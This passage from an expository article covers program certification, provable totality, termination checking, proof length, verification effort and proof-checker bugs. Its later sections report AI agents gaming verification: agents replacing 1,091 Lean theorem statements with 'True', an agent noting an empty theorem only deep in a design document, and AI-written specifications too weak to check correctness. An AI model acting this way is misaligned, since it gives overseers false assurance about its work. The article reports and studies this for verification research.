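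The result for BMC, the in-kernel cache for Memcached, doesn't isolate the overhead of the checks either. Rex performs slightly better despite its extra checks, which Jia and colleagues attribute to compiler optimisations and to Rex not splitting the code into seven programs, as BMC does.

### Unsafe code with a proof of its own

When the usual rules cannot certify a piece of code, a Rust programmer can add run-time checks or label the code "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler cannot check. For example, the standard library has a function that splits an array in two and returns a reference to each part, so that a program can change both. The parts do not overlap, but the borrow checker treats the array as one piece of data and would reject the function if it were written in ordinary Rust. The function therefore uses unsafe code, after checking at run time that the dividing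 point lies within the array.

Unsafe code inside a library could undermine the safety of every program that calls it, even if the compiler has checked the rest of the program. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gives the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic subset of Rust. The proof includes a verification condition for each library that uses unsafe features. If the library meets its condition, ordinary Rust programs can call it and remain safe. The paper also proves that some of Rust's most important libraries meet their conditions.

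This combines two proof systems. The type rules are simple enough for the compiler to apply automatically, and they cover most code. A more powerful logic covers the exceptions, but people have to construct its proofs. They do this only once for each library, and the proof adds no run-time overhead and never stops a program.

Rex forbids unsafe code in extensions, but about 360 lines of it remain in the library that connects them to the kernel, because the Rust compiler cannot check the kernel's C functions. Jia and colleagues leave these lines to trusted maintainers and do not offer a proof like RustBelt's for them.

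## What programs with a termination proof can compute

If a safety policy allows guards, a weak theory restricts only which program texts a builder can certify. If a program must also be proved to always finish, a weak theory also restricts what certified programs can compute, because a guard cannot make a program finish its work.

### Provably total functions

A function on the whole numbers is total if it has a value for every input. A function f is provably total in a theory T if some program computes f and T proves that this program stops on every input. In symbols, T proves

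∀x ∃y φ(x, y), "for every input x there is an output y",

where φ(x, y) is a Σ₁ formula that is true exactly when f(x) = y, such as "the program stops on x with output y". Pérez-Acle's requirement that a program answer every input has the same form.

Freund explains why φ must be Σ₁. Otherwise one could describe f by the formula "if every input has an output, then y is the output for x". Logic alone proves that each x has a y that satisfies this formula, so every computable function would be provably total.

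The definition requires only one suitable program. A function may be provably total even though some of its programs have no termination proof, as in this example:

```
1   read x
2   if a number up to x codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, loop forever
3   return x
```

If T is consistent, the program stops on every input. T cannot prove this, because it would then also prove its own consistency. But the program computes f(x) = x, which is provably total because T can easily prove that a program that returns x immediately always stops.

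### A function that the theory misses

Choosing a different program does not always help. If T is sound and a machine can list its axioms, some total computable function has no program with a termination proof in T. The construction is as follows:

1. Go through all proofs in T in a fixed order and keep those whose conclusion is that some program stops on every input. This gives a list of programs p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on.
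2. Let D be the program that, on input n, finds pₙ, runs it on n and adds one to the result.
3. Since T is sound, pₙ stops on n. D therefore stops on every input.
4. D and pₙ give different results on input n, so no program on the list computes the same function as D.

If T proved that some program for this function always stops, that program would be on the list. Because every theory misses some functions in this way, Avigad (2017) suggests in *Proof Theory* measuring a theory's strength by its set of provably total functions.

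The argument requires only that a machine can list the programs and that they all stop. So no such list covers every total computable function, whether or not the list comes from a theory. By contrast, a machine can list safe programs that cover every safe behaviour, apart from delays, by listing the guarded version of every program.

T proves that D stops on each particular input, because the steps of the calculation can be written out as a proof in T. But T cannot prove that D stops on every input, because that would need the premise that every program T proves to stop does stop. A stronger theory may prove this premise, and so prove that D always stops, but the same construction then gives a function that no program with a termination proof in the stronger theory computes.

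Adding true safety statements to T as axioms does not enlarge the set of functions that are provably total. Suppose Q is a safe program that T cannot certify, and T with the added axiom Safe(Q) proves that a program P always stops. Let P′ alternate between running P and searching for a violation by Q, stopping as soon as either task finishes. T already proves that P′ always stops, because P stops if Q is safe and the search succeeds if Q is unsafe. Since Q is safe, the search never succeeds, and P′ gives the same outputs as P. The function P computes was therefore already provably total in T.

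The same argument works for any number of true safety axioms, since a proof uses only finitely many of them. Adding every true safety statement to T as an axiom would let T certify every safe program, but it would not change T's provably total functions.

### A ladder of theories

Logicians have worked out the provably total functions of many theories. Four kinds of theory, from weakest to strongest, give a rough ladder:

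| Theory | Provably total functions | Example | A function it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain weak arithmetics | Those computable in polynomial time | Multiplying two numbers | 2ˣ |
| IΣ₁ (induction for Σ₁ formulas only) | The primitive recursive functions | 2ˣ | The Ackermann function |
| Peano arithmetic | Those of Gödel's System T | The Ackermann function | The length of hereditary Goodstein sequences |
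| Second-order arithmetic | Those of Girard's System F | The length of hereditary Goodstein sequences | The output of any given System F program |

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. The function 2ˣ cannot be computed in polynomial time because its output is too long. A 20-digit binary number x can be as large as about a million, and 2ˣ then has about a million binary digits.

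In these weak theories, the form of the induction axiom determines how much a program can compute. *Applicative theories can count* (Antonelli, Ertel and Skapinakis, 2026) describes theories for classes of functions ranging from those of very shallow circuits to those computable with a polynomial amount of memory. One of the axioms comes in two versions. The first goes through a number digit by digit, like a loop with one pass per digit. The second goes through all smaller numbers one at a time, which takes exponentially more passes and gives a much larger class. Allowing "or" in the second version gives exactly the functions computable with polynomial memory. Antonelli and colleagues also note that a slightly less restricted form of induction already reaches the primitive recursive functions.

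Primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop starts. Freund shows how to extract such a program from a termination proof in IΣ₁. One first rewrites the proof so that its intermediate statements are simple, then replaces each "there is a y" with "there is a y up to" some explicit bound. Where the proof uses induction, an earlier part supplies a function g that turns a bound for case n into a bound for case n + 1. A loop that starts from the bound for case 0 and applies g n times therefore computes a bound for case n. The proof contains finitely many inductions, so the program needs only finitely many nested loops.

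System T is a small programming language in which every program stops. Its loops can build functions as well as numbers, so one pass of a loop can turn a function into a faster-growing one. System F drops the built-in loops but allows programs that take types as arguments, which makes it far more powerful. According to the tutorial *System F*, the language has a type for the function that applies its argument to itself, though every program still stops. Statements in the matching theory, second-order arithmetic, can be about all sets of numbers as well as all numbers.

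### Where primitive recursion ends

The Ackermann function has three defining equations:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

For example, A(2, 1) = A(1, A(2, 0)) = A(1, A(1, 1)) = A(1, 3) = 5. The first few rows are:

| m | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | Any n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | n + 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n + 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2n + 3 |
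| 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 |
| 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65,536 − 3 | a tower of n + 3 twos, minus 3 |

The last number shown for n = 2 has 19,729 digits.

Entry n in row m + 1 is the result of starting from 1 and applying the function in row m n + 1 times. A program for each new row therefore needs one more loop around the program for the previous row. Every row is primitive recursive, but a program for the whole table would need more and more nested loops as m grows. Freund proves that every primitive recursive function eventually stays below some function in a closely related family. A(n, n) eventually overtakes every row, so it is not primitive recursive.

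The usual proof that A always has a value uses induction on m to show that, for every n, A(m, n) has a value. This is a Π₂ statement, and IΣ₁ allows induction only for Σ₁ statements. Peano arithmetic has no such restriction, so it proves that A is total. In System T, a loop that runs m times can compute A by turning each row into the next.

### Where Peano arithmetic ends

A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in base 2. At each step, one replaces the base with the next larger number, subtracts 1, and writes the result in the new base. In the simple version, the exponents stay the same when the base changes. In the hereditary version, one also writes the exponents in the current base, so they change too. Starting from 4 = 2², the two versions begin like this:

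| Base | Simple version | Hereditary version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2² = 4 | 2² = 4 |
| 3 | 3² − 1 = 8 | 3³ − 1 = 26 |
| 4 | 9 | 41 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 |
| 6 | 11 | 83 |
| 7 | 11 | 109 |

The simple sequence stays at 11 until base 12, then falls by 1 at each step and reaches 0 after 21 steps. The hereditary sequence also reaches 0, but only after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits. In Freund's example, which starts from 42, the simple sequence continues with 272, 1,089 and 3,250, while the hereditary sequence passes a trillion at the first step.

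Replacing the base in each term with an infinite number ω shows why all these sequences end. The simple sequence from 4 then begins ω², ω·2 + 2, ω·2 + 1, ω·2, ω + 5. One compares such expressions by their highest powers first, as one compares decimal numbers by their leading digits. Changing the base leaves the expression unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. These expressions stand for ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

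The simple version needs only ordinals whose exponents are natural numbers. Freund proves that the number of steps grows faster than any primitive recursive function of the starting number. IΣ₁ therefore cannot prove that every simple sequence ends, but Peano arithmetic can.

In the hereditary version, ω appears in the exponents too, as in ω^ω, and larger starting numbers give taller towers. The first ordinal above all these finite towers is ε₀. For any one tower, Peano arithmetic can prove that no sequence of ordinals below it decreases forever, but it cannot prove this for all ordinals below ε₀ at once. It proves that each particular hereditary sequence ends, since calculating the sequence to its end is a proof, but it does not prove that all of them end.

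These ordinals also describe the provably total functions of Peano arithmetic. Suppose a function attaches an ordinal to each call and calls itself only with a smaller one. If all the ordinals lie below a fixed tower, Peano arithmetic can prove that the function stops. Every provably total function has a program of this kind.

### What a termination method reveals about running time

Automatic termination provers usually rely on much simpler arguments, many of which also prove an upper bound on the program's running time. *Proof Theory at Work* (Moser 2009) reviews such bounds for programs written as rewrite rules, which replace one expression with another.

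The two addition axioms of Robinson arithmetic become rewrite rules when we replace the left side with the right: x + 0 → x and x + Sy → S(x + y). A polynomial interpretation assigns every expression a natural number that each rewriting step lowers, which proves that rewriting stops. For these rules, we can give 0 the value 1, let S add 1, and give x + y the value of x plus twice the value of y. The calculation of 1 + 1 then goes from S0 + S0 to S(S0 + 0) to SS0, with values 6, 5 and 3.

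The starting value limits the number of steps, so a proof of this kind also gives a bound on running time. Moser reports the following bounds for three standard methods, each of which is the best possible:

- Polynomial interpretations prove termination only for systems whose number of steps is at most doubly exponential in the size of the starting expression.
- The multiset path order, which ranks the symbols and uses the ranking to compare expressions, works only for systems with a primitive recursive bound.
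- The lexicographic path order, which also compares arguments in a fixed order, allows bounds that grow as fast as the Ackermann function and somewhat faster.

Moser gives three rewrite rules that essentially compute the Ackermann function. No ranking of their symbols lets the multiset path order prove termination, because such a proof would imply a primitive recursive bound. Another method, the Knuth–Bendix order, does prove termination. Wilfried Buchholz showed that IΣ₁ can carry out the termination proofs that use the multiset path order, which explains the primitive recursive bound.

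A method for ordinary loops has a similar limit. In 2004 Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko proved that a program stops if every pair of an earlier and a later state falls under at least one of finitely many relations, none of which allows an endless descent. One relation might be "x has become smaller" and another "y has become smaller". *Reverse mathematical bounds for the Termination Theorem* (Steila and Yokoyama, 2018) shows that if each step of the program is primitive recursive and each relation has a primitive recursive bound, the program has one too.

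Simple methods can prove more in combination than separately. Moser describes a modern technique that splits a termination problem into parts. It proves that the Ackermann-like rules terminate by using a polynomial interpretation and one other simple criterion, neither of which could have proved this directly.

### Languages that accept only terminating programs

Agda, Rocq and Lean are programming languages that also serve as proof assistants. In them, as in LF, the language of the first proof-carrying systems, a proof is a program whose type is the statement it proves. A function that only calls itself would fit any type, so it would count as a proof of 0 = 1. To keep their logic consistent, these languages accept a recursive definition as part of a proof only if they can establish that it stops.

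The simplest check looks at how the data is built. Every number except 0 is one more than a smaller number, and every non-empty list is an item followed by a shorter list. The check accepts a function if each recursive call receives a piece of the original argument, such as n − 1 or the rest of the list. The following function counts how many halvings take n down to 1:

```
halvings(n):
    if n ≤ 1, return 0
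    otherwise return 1 + halvings(n / 2), rounding n / 2 down
```

It always stops, because n / 2 is smaller than n whenever n is greater than 1. But the check refuses it as written, because n / 2 is the output of another function and the check does not recognise it as a piece of n. A programmer can get the same behaviour by adding a counter k:

```
count(k, n):
    if k = 0 or n ≤ 1, return 0
    otherwise return 1 + count(k - 1, n / 2)

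halvings(n) = count(n, n)
```

Now k decreases by 1 at each call, so the definition passes. Reaching 1 always takes fewer than n halvings, so k never reaches 0 too early. For n = 10 the values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, and k falls only from 10 to 7. Alternatively, the programmer can keep the first version and prove that n / 2 is smaller than n if Lean doesn't find a proof automatically.

The termination checks differ between languages. Agda accepts the three Ackermann equations as written, because in each recursive call either m gets smaller or m stays the same and n gets smaller. Rocq's basic check requires a single argument that gets smaller in every call, and neither m nor n does. The programmer therefore has to define each row by a separate inner recursion, much as in System T. All three languages have theories far stronger than IΣ₁, so they can prove that the Ackermann function is total.

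The eBPF verifier has accepted loops since 2019, but it checks basic loops by simulating every iteration, within its limit of a million instructions, rather than by induction. If the number of iterations depends on an input with no known limit, the programmer has to add a test that ends the loop after a fixed number of iterations. A program accepted this way stops within a fixed number of steps on every input, which is a much tighter restriction than polynomial time.

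The counter trick works whenever the language can compute a large enough starting value for k. The functions that languages like System T cannot compute are therefore those for which no program has a number of steps bounded by a function in the language.

### Why such a language cannot usually interpret itself

An interpreter takes the code of a program and an input, and returns the program's output. Most programming languages can express their own interpreter, but a language in which every program stops usually cannot. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give a short proof. Suppose the language contains an interpreter u, so that u(code of f, x) = f(x) for every program f. If the language can add one, it also contains the program

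p(x) = u(x, x) + 1.

Let c be the code of p. Then p(c) = u(c, c) + 1 = p(c) + 1, which is impossible. In a language that allows endless loops, p would run forever on c. The argument is the same as for the program D, with an interpreter in place of the list of proofs. A stronger language may still be able to express the interpreter. For example, System F can express one for System T.

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, a typed language that extends System F with functions from types to types and in which every program stops. Many researchers had concluded that no such language could have a self-interpreter. In the paper's encoding, the type of a code depends on the type of the program it represents, and the interpreter turns the code back into a program of that type. In u(x, x), the same x has to be both the code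 of a function and an input to that function. F-omega has no type that allows this, so the interpreter does not lead to the contradiction.

Their result depends on what counts as an interpreter. Brown and Palsberg required a code to have no computation left to do, and different programs to have different codes. Andrej Bauer (2016), in *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, pointed out that nearly any total language with numbers and pairs has an interpreter that meets these conditions. For example, one can encode a program as its fully simplified form paired with a number coding its original text. The "interpreter" then only has to return the first item, because the encoding has already simplified the program. Bauer called this an abuse of the definition, since Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has a useful structure that this one lacks, and asked for a better definition.

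A practical interpreter reads a program as a string, checks its types and reports any errors. These strings, or codes, all have the same type, so a program can take its own code as input. Ding and Zhang show that F-omega cannot express both an interpreter of this kind and an operation that combines the codes of a function and an input into the code for applying the function to the input. Brown and Palsberg overturned a belief about typed codes, but the theorem that no total language can compute all its own functions from untyped codes still holds.

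A related kind of program, a self-reducer, turns the code of an expression into the code of its result, such as the code of "3 + 5" into the code of "8". Bauer proved that System T has no self-reducer for the usual codes. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (2024), Greg Brown built one that takes a step limit k as an extra input and gives the right result if k is large enough. No System T program can compute a large enough k from the code, because combining that program with Brown's would give the self-reducer that Bauer ruled out.

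Researchers differ on whether other total languages can have self-reducers. *A Study In Meta* (Verkleij, 2021) concludes that a typed language in which every program stops can evaluate its own programs. Three years later, Brown wrote that no such self-reducer existed. The answer also depends on the encoding. Brown notes that if the encoding already simplifies each program, a function that returns its input unchanged counts as a self-reducer.

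### How much the limit matters in practice

A weak theory can bound the running time of nearly every algorithm in everyday use. Insertion sort takes at most about n² steps on a list of n items, and Moser notes that automated tools can easily prove that it stops. Such a theory can also handle much slower algorithms. A program that always stops within 2ⁿ steps, or even within a tower of n twos, computes a primitive recursive function. If a function is not primitive recursive, every program for it exceeds any such bound on infinitely many inputs and takes too long on those inputs to be practical.

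A step limit makes termination easy to prove for any program, as long as "gave up" is an allowed answer. At a billion steps per second, a program would need about 40 trillion years to reach a limit of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The limited program therefore gives the same answers as the original for as long as anyone could wait, and even a very weak theory proves that it stops. Requiring a termination proof thus places almost no restriction on a program's observable behaviour.

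But the proof establishes only that the program either answers or gives up. If a policy requires an answer, the builder must also prove that the program never gives up, which means bounding the original program's running time. This is usually easy for a controller with a few short loops, but harder for algorithms that are fast on typical inputs and have an enormous worst case. One example is deciding whether a Petri net, a model of processes that run at the same time, can reach a given state. Every algorithm that solves this problem has a worst-case running time that grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, so IΣ₁ cannot prove that any of them always answers.

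A "gave up" result is also of little use when the program is itself a proof. In Rocq, a function that returns a suitable y for every x proves that such a y always exists. If the function may give up instead, it proves only that for every x, either a suitable y exists or the search fails.

The limit applies directly to proof checkers for total languages. To decide whether two types are equal, Rocq's checker may have to evaluate Rocq programs that appear inside them. Rocq cannot prove without an extra assumption that this evaluation always finishes, because such a proof would imply that Rocq's theory is consistent. A step limit would ensure that the checker always stops, but it would also make the checker reject some valid proofs.

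## What certification costs in program size, proof length and labour

Even when a certifiable program for a job exists, the program or its proof may be too long to write down, or the proof may take more work than anyone can pay for.

### Longer programs

Manuel Blum's size theorem, proved in 1967, shows that some programs must be far longer in a language in which every program stops. For any increasing computable function f, such as n² or 2ⁿ, some function g has a program p in an ordinary language and can also be computed in the restricted one, but only by programs longer than f(length of p).

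There is a short proof for languages that can join finitely many programs into one, as the usual ones can. Choose a number n, and let p be this ordinary program:

```
1   read x
2   run every restricted program of length up to f(n) on x
3   return one more than the largest result
```

1. p always stops, because it runs finitely many programs and each of them stops.
2. On every input, p returns a larger number than any restricted program of length up to f(n). A restricted program for the same function must therefore be longer than f(n).
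3. Such a program exists. It contains the text of every program that line 2 runs, carries them out one after another and adds one to the largest result.
4. p does not contain those texts. It generates and interprets them, so only the digits of n change from one p to the next. For large n, p has at most n characters, and f(length of p) is at most f(n).

Suppose the fixed part of p takes 10,000 characters and f(n) is n². With n = 10,005, p has 10,005 characters, and every restricted program for the same function has more than 100 million. The program p is shorter because it uses the interpreter in line 2, which the restricted language usually cannot express.

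Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, prove a more general form of the theorem, which holds for any suitable class of always-stopping programs that a machine can list. The programs that a theory T proves to stop are one such class. Their main example is the primitive recursive functions. A programmer can compute all of these without conditional jumps, but jumps can make the programs drastically shorter.

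The functions in the proof are artificial and take extremely long to compute. The huge increase in program size also affects only builders who must prove that a program gives an answer. Others can use a guard or a step limit, which adds little to a program's length.

### Longer proofs

In 1936 Gödel announced a similar result about proofs. A stronger theory can shorten the proofs of some statements by more than any computable factor, even when the weaker theory can also prove them. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a simple argument that also works for safety certificates.

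Let Q be the program that searches for a contradiction in T and writes to B[8] if it finds one. If T is consistent, Q is safe but T does not certify it. Let T⁺ be T plus the axiom Safe(Q). For any program R, let Q&R be a program that simulates Q and R side by side and commits a violation only after both have committed one.

1. T⁺ certifies Q&R in a few lines, whatever R does, because Q never commits a violation.
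2. For some programs R, T also certifies Q&R. Suppose its shortest certificate were never longer than f(length of the T⁺ certificate), for some computable f.
3. A machine could then determine whether T certifies Q&R, by trying every string up to that length.
4. T certifies Q&R exactly if T with the axiom "Q is unsafe" certifies R. This second theory is consistent, because T does not prove that Q is safe.
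5. The machine could therefore determine which programs a consistent theory certifies, and no machine can do this.

So no computable f limits how much longer the certificates in T can be.

A more concrete example is a program that tests every string of up to n symbols to see whether it is a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and then stops. For every n, T can certify this program by going through all the strings. A certificate in T⁺ takes only a few lines and the digits of n. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that, for standard theories, the length of the shortest certificate in T grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, so it soon becomes too long to store.

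A host that limits certificate size could accept more programs by adopting a stronger theory, even if all of those programs already had proofs in the weaker theory.

### Time bounds that are true but not provable

Juris Hartmanis asked how the theory of running time would change if a time bound counted only when someone could prove it. He concluded that the results "change quite radically" (quoted in Sachse-Åkerlind).

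The contradiction search gives a simple case:

```
1   read an input of length n
2   spend n steps testing candidates for a proof of 0 = 1 in T
3   if one turns up, keep running for 2ⁿ steps
4   otherwise stop after n² steps
```

If T is consistent, this program never takes more than about n² steps. But T cannot prove that it takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps, even if the proof may ignore finitely many inputs, because the program would find any contradiction in T on every sufficiently long input.

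Here the builder can write another program that counts to n² and stops. The harder question is whether every problem that some program solves within a bound also has a program that provably keeps to that bound. Hartmanis found that this is true for a natural class of memory bounds, those of at least n cells that equal the memory used by some machine that always stops. The builder adds a guard that first runs that machine to mark off the allowed cells, then runs the original program inside the marks and stops it before it uses any cell outside them. T can prove that the guarded program keeps to the bound, and a program that never needed more memory behaves as before.

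For time, the answer is no for some bounds. The guard can fail because a clock uses up some of the time it measures. Sachse-Åkerlind shows that the answer can also depend on what the proof must contain. For infinitely many bounds, every function computable within the bound on all but finitely many inputs has a program that provably meets the bound on all but finitely many inputs. Some of these functions have no such program if the proof must also name an input from which the bound holds.

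Sachse-Åkerlind cites an earlier result by Gordon on running time and provable totality. For a given theory, there is a single computable time limit t such that a total computable function is provably total exactly when some program computes it within t on all but finitely many inputs. If the function is not provably total, every program that computes it exceeds t on infinitely many inputs.

### The labour of proving by hand

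Practical certificates are long for more ordinary reasons, and producing them has mainly taken people's time. The best-known figures come from seL4, a microkernel (a small operating-system kernel that leaves most services to ordinary programs), and from the compiler CompCert.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed the first correctness proof for the seL4 kernel in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. It shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows, under assumptions about the hardware and some unverified code. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that the developers have since added proofs about access control and information flow, and have linked the proof to the compiled binary.

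Klein's team also recorded how much work later changes took, and found that the size of a code change was a poor guide to the proof work it required. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a person-week to verify. Another change, which added single-use permissions for replying to a message, affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke facts about permissions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

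Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *CompCert4Lean* that the first verified version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq, including the compiler itself, and took about three person-years over five years. The corresponding parts of version 3.17 have 149,038 lines, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the whole development has taken several dozen person-years. The main theorem covers the steps from a parsed C program to assembly code, but not parsing, assembling or linking. Some of the compiler needs no correctness proof of its own. For example, an unverified algorithm chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker accepts or rejects each choice.

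### How AI models do on benchmarks

AI models now write many such proofs, but their success depends heavily on the task. DafnyBench gives a model Dafny programs with their specifications, and the model must fill in missing invariants and other hints that the verifier needs. Vericoding supplies only a formal specification, and the model must write both the code and the proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets the same task for 43 whole software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all. VeriContest includes a task that starts from a description in words, so the model must write the specification too.

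| Benchmark | Specification | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | supplied | about 89% for one model, 96% for all models combined |
| Vericoding, Lean tasks | supplied | 27% |
| Vero | supplied and reviewed by people | 27 of 43 projects |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | written by the AI | 7.8% of attempts |

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the DafnyBench figures. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the Vericoding figure, which dates from that benchmark's release in 2025. The VeriContest figure comes from a system that Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues present in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026). That system used Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer among the strongest models, so current models may do considerably better.

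Vero counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. Ten of the 43 projects remained unsolved by any agent tested. Ye and colleagues found that on these projects, agents tended to try to prove each specification separately, without building a shared library of lemmas. On some projects, agents benefited from being free to choose the code, because they could write a simpler algorithm that was easier to verify. On harder projects, they rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere.

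Ye and colleagues also guarded against specifications that were wrong or impossible to meet. An agent may submit a proof that a supplied specification cannot be satisfied or that the reference code is incorrect, and such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. The grader rejects new axioms and changes to the specifications, because either could make a proof trivial.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a seL4 theorem in Isabelle that two reasoning models failed to prove. Each model reasoned for only about a minute, so this is weak evidence about agents that can work for hours and test their attempts.

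### Proofs of too little

When an AI writes the specification as well as the code, a high acceptance rate may be only weak evidence that the programs are correct. Vempaty and colleagues reran a published method for generating Dafny programs, again with Claude Opus 4.7, on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition, the clause that states what must be true of a function's result. Dafny had proved that these programs stop and contain no errors such as an index out of range, but not that they return the right answers. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification.

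Such a reference is easy to check for, but a useful postcondition may not need one, and a specification may be too weak even with one. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative, so a function that always returns 0 satisfies it.

Their own system accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5 percent of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on VeriContest failed hidden tests. If the tests and the tools are correct, these programs meet their formal specifications without doing what the task required.

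### Two large projects

In 2026, AI agents also wrote the proofs for two systems comparable to seL4 and CompCert. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used for teaching, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Wang and colleagues moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean.

| Project | Size | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof | about 20 person-years |
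| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, 1.6 million lines of Rocq | two researchers with AI agents, 102 days |
| CompCert, first version | 42,000 lines of compiler and proof | about 3 person-years |
| CompCert in Lean | 391,963 lines of compiler and proof | one expert with AI agents, about six weeks |

The two researchers spent at most 204 person-days on xv6, assuming both worked on it every day. They paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, and also paid to rent computers. The proof is about ten times as long per line of code as seL4's, but nobody has to read most of it, because Rocq checks it.

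The two kernel proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the processor, so it does not depend on the compiler. It also covers several processor cores running at once. Its final theorem restricts what the system can print on the console. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This is a safety property, so a system that printed nothing would also satisfy it. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, including some that could crash it.

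The CompCert project had an easier starting point, since a complete proof already existed in Rocq. One expert sent the agents 1,071 messages over the six weeks, only three of which gave technical direction. The agents met all 4,908 proof obligations, but translating the statements needed more attention than the proofs. The first review found 1,091 theorems whose statements the agents had replaced with "True", which Lean accepts at once. About 59 percent of the text the models processed went into reviewing and repairing definitions and statements, against about 27 percent for the main proving stage.

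Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar problem. Late in the project, they found that their theorem about recovering files after a crash was empty, because it assumed every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

Some later changes take much less work with agents. The researchers updated xv6 26 times during the project, and each time the new binary invalidated proofs that mentioned particular addresses. An agent repaired them within several hours. But most of these repairs were mechanical, so they do not show that a change like seL4's new reply permissions would now take little work. Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the xv6 work.

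Agents can also improve verified programs. In 24 hours, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added three optimisations, with proofs, to the Lean version of CompCert. Compiled programs then ran 11.7 percent faster than with the original CompCert, although compiling them took about twice as long. The same model achieved a 2.3 percent speedup on the Rocq version, but it made only one attempt in each language, so the difference may be partly luck. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that rewrite other Lean programs to run faster and prove that the new versions are equivalent to the old.

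People still had to decide how to organise the larger proof. For xv6's file system, the agents first described every function in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to work with. They finished the proofs only after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce files, directories and a directory tree as separate concepts. Several other tasks stalled for days until the researchers stopped the agent, discarded its work and gave a new agent a more precise goal.

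## What a certificate takes for granted

A host that holds a certificate still has to make some assumptions before it can conclude that the running system is safe. Kang and Kim list four conditions:

1. The checker is sound, so everything it accepts really is a proof in the theory T.
2. T is consistent.
3. The specification, which is the formal definition of a violation, expresses what people mean by safety.
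4. The mathematical model of how the program runs matches the deployed system.

A model can leave out something that affects safety. In the array example, the invariant proof covers every write the program makes, but a network card may write to memory independently. If the model contains only the program and its array, data next to the array could change even though the proof is valid.

The soundness of the checker and the consistency of T are Π₁ statements, like Safe(P), so no number of successful checks can prove them. No proof in T can show that the specification or the model is right, because that requires comparing the formal specification with what people want, or the formal model with a physical machine.

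### Bugs in proof checkers

BCF, which asks an outside solver for a proof when the Linux verifier would otherwise reject a program, relies on a checker of about 5,000 lines. While writing a formal description of that checker, the researchers behind *Keel* found 13 bugs in it:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Proof steps accepted without a check | 1 |
| Unsound rules | 6 |
| Unsoundness due to missing checks | 4 |
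| Memory errors | 2 |

The unsound rules include algebraic identities that hold for whole numbers but can fail in fixed-width arithmetic, where a large product wraps around. The unchecked steps made up 7.2 percent of all steps in the certificates for one set of 361 program files.

Honest users would hardly have noticed the bugs, because the solver's proofs were valid whether or not the checker examined every step. Keel later accepted every certificate in BCF's collection that BCF's own checker had accepted. The bugs matter when somebody forges a certificate, and the Keel team confirmed that a Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted some forgeries. Running a checker on honest proofs therefore gives little evidence that the checker is sound.

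Lean's proof checker, also called a kernel, has had similar trouble. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, its developers fixed at least eight faults that could lead Lean to accept a proof of a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it (Lean 2026). Version 4.32.2 fixed another six days later. According to Lean's notes, version 4.33.0 fixed three more, and possibly a fourth, and version 4.33.1 fixed the last three. Version 4.33.1 also banned old versions of an arithmetic library whose bugs could produce false results.

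The notes for version 4.34.0, released in September, describe the last three faults again. Two were in the kernel and one in the memory management of the runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all three after using the company's internal models to look for them. According to the Lean project, each required a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources and not to a team that only checks its own work.

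One defence is to check each proof with several programs. Lean hosts independent checkers, including one called nanoda, because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that neither would catch alone. This worked for some of the 2026 faults. For example, nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent built from one of Selsam's findings, but it accepted a false proof based on another finding.

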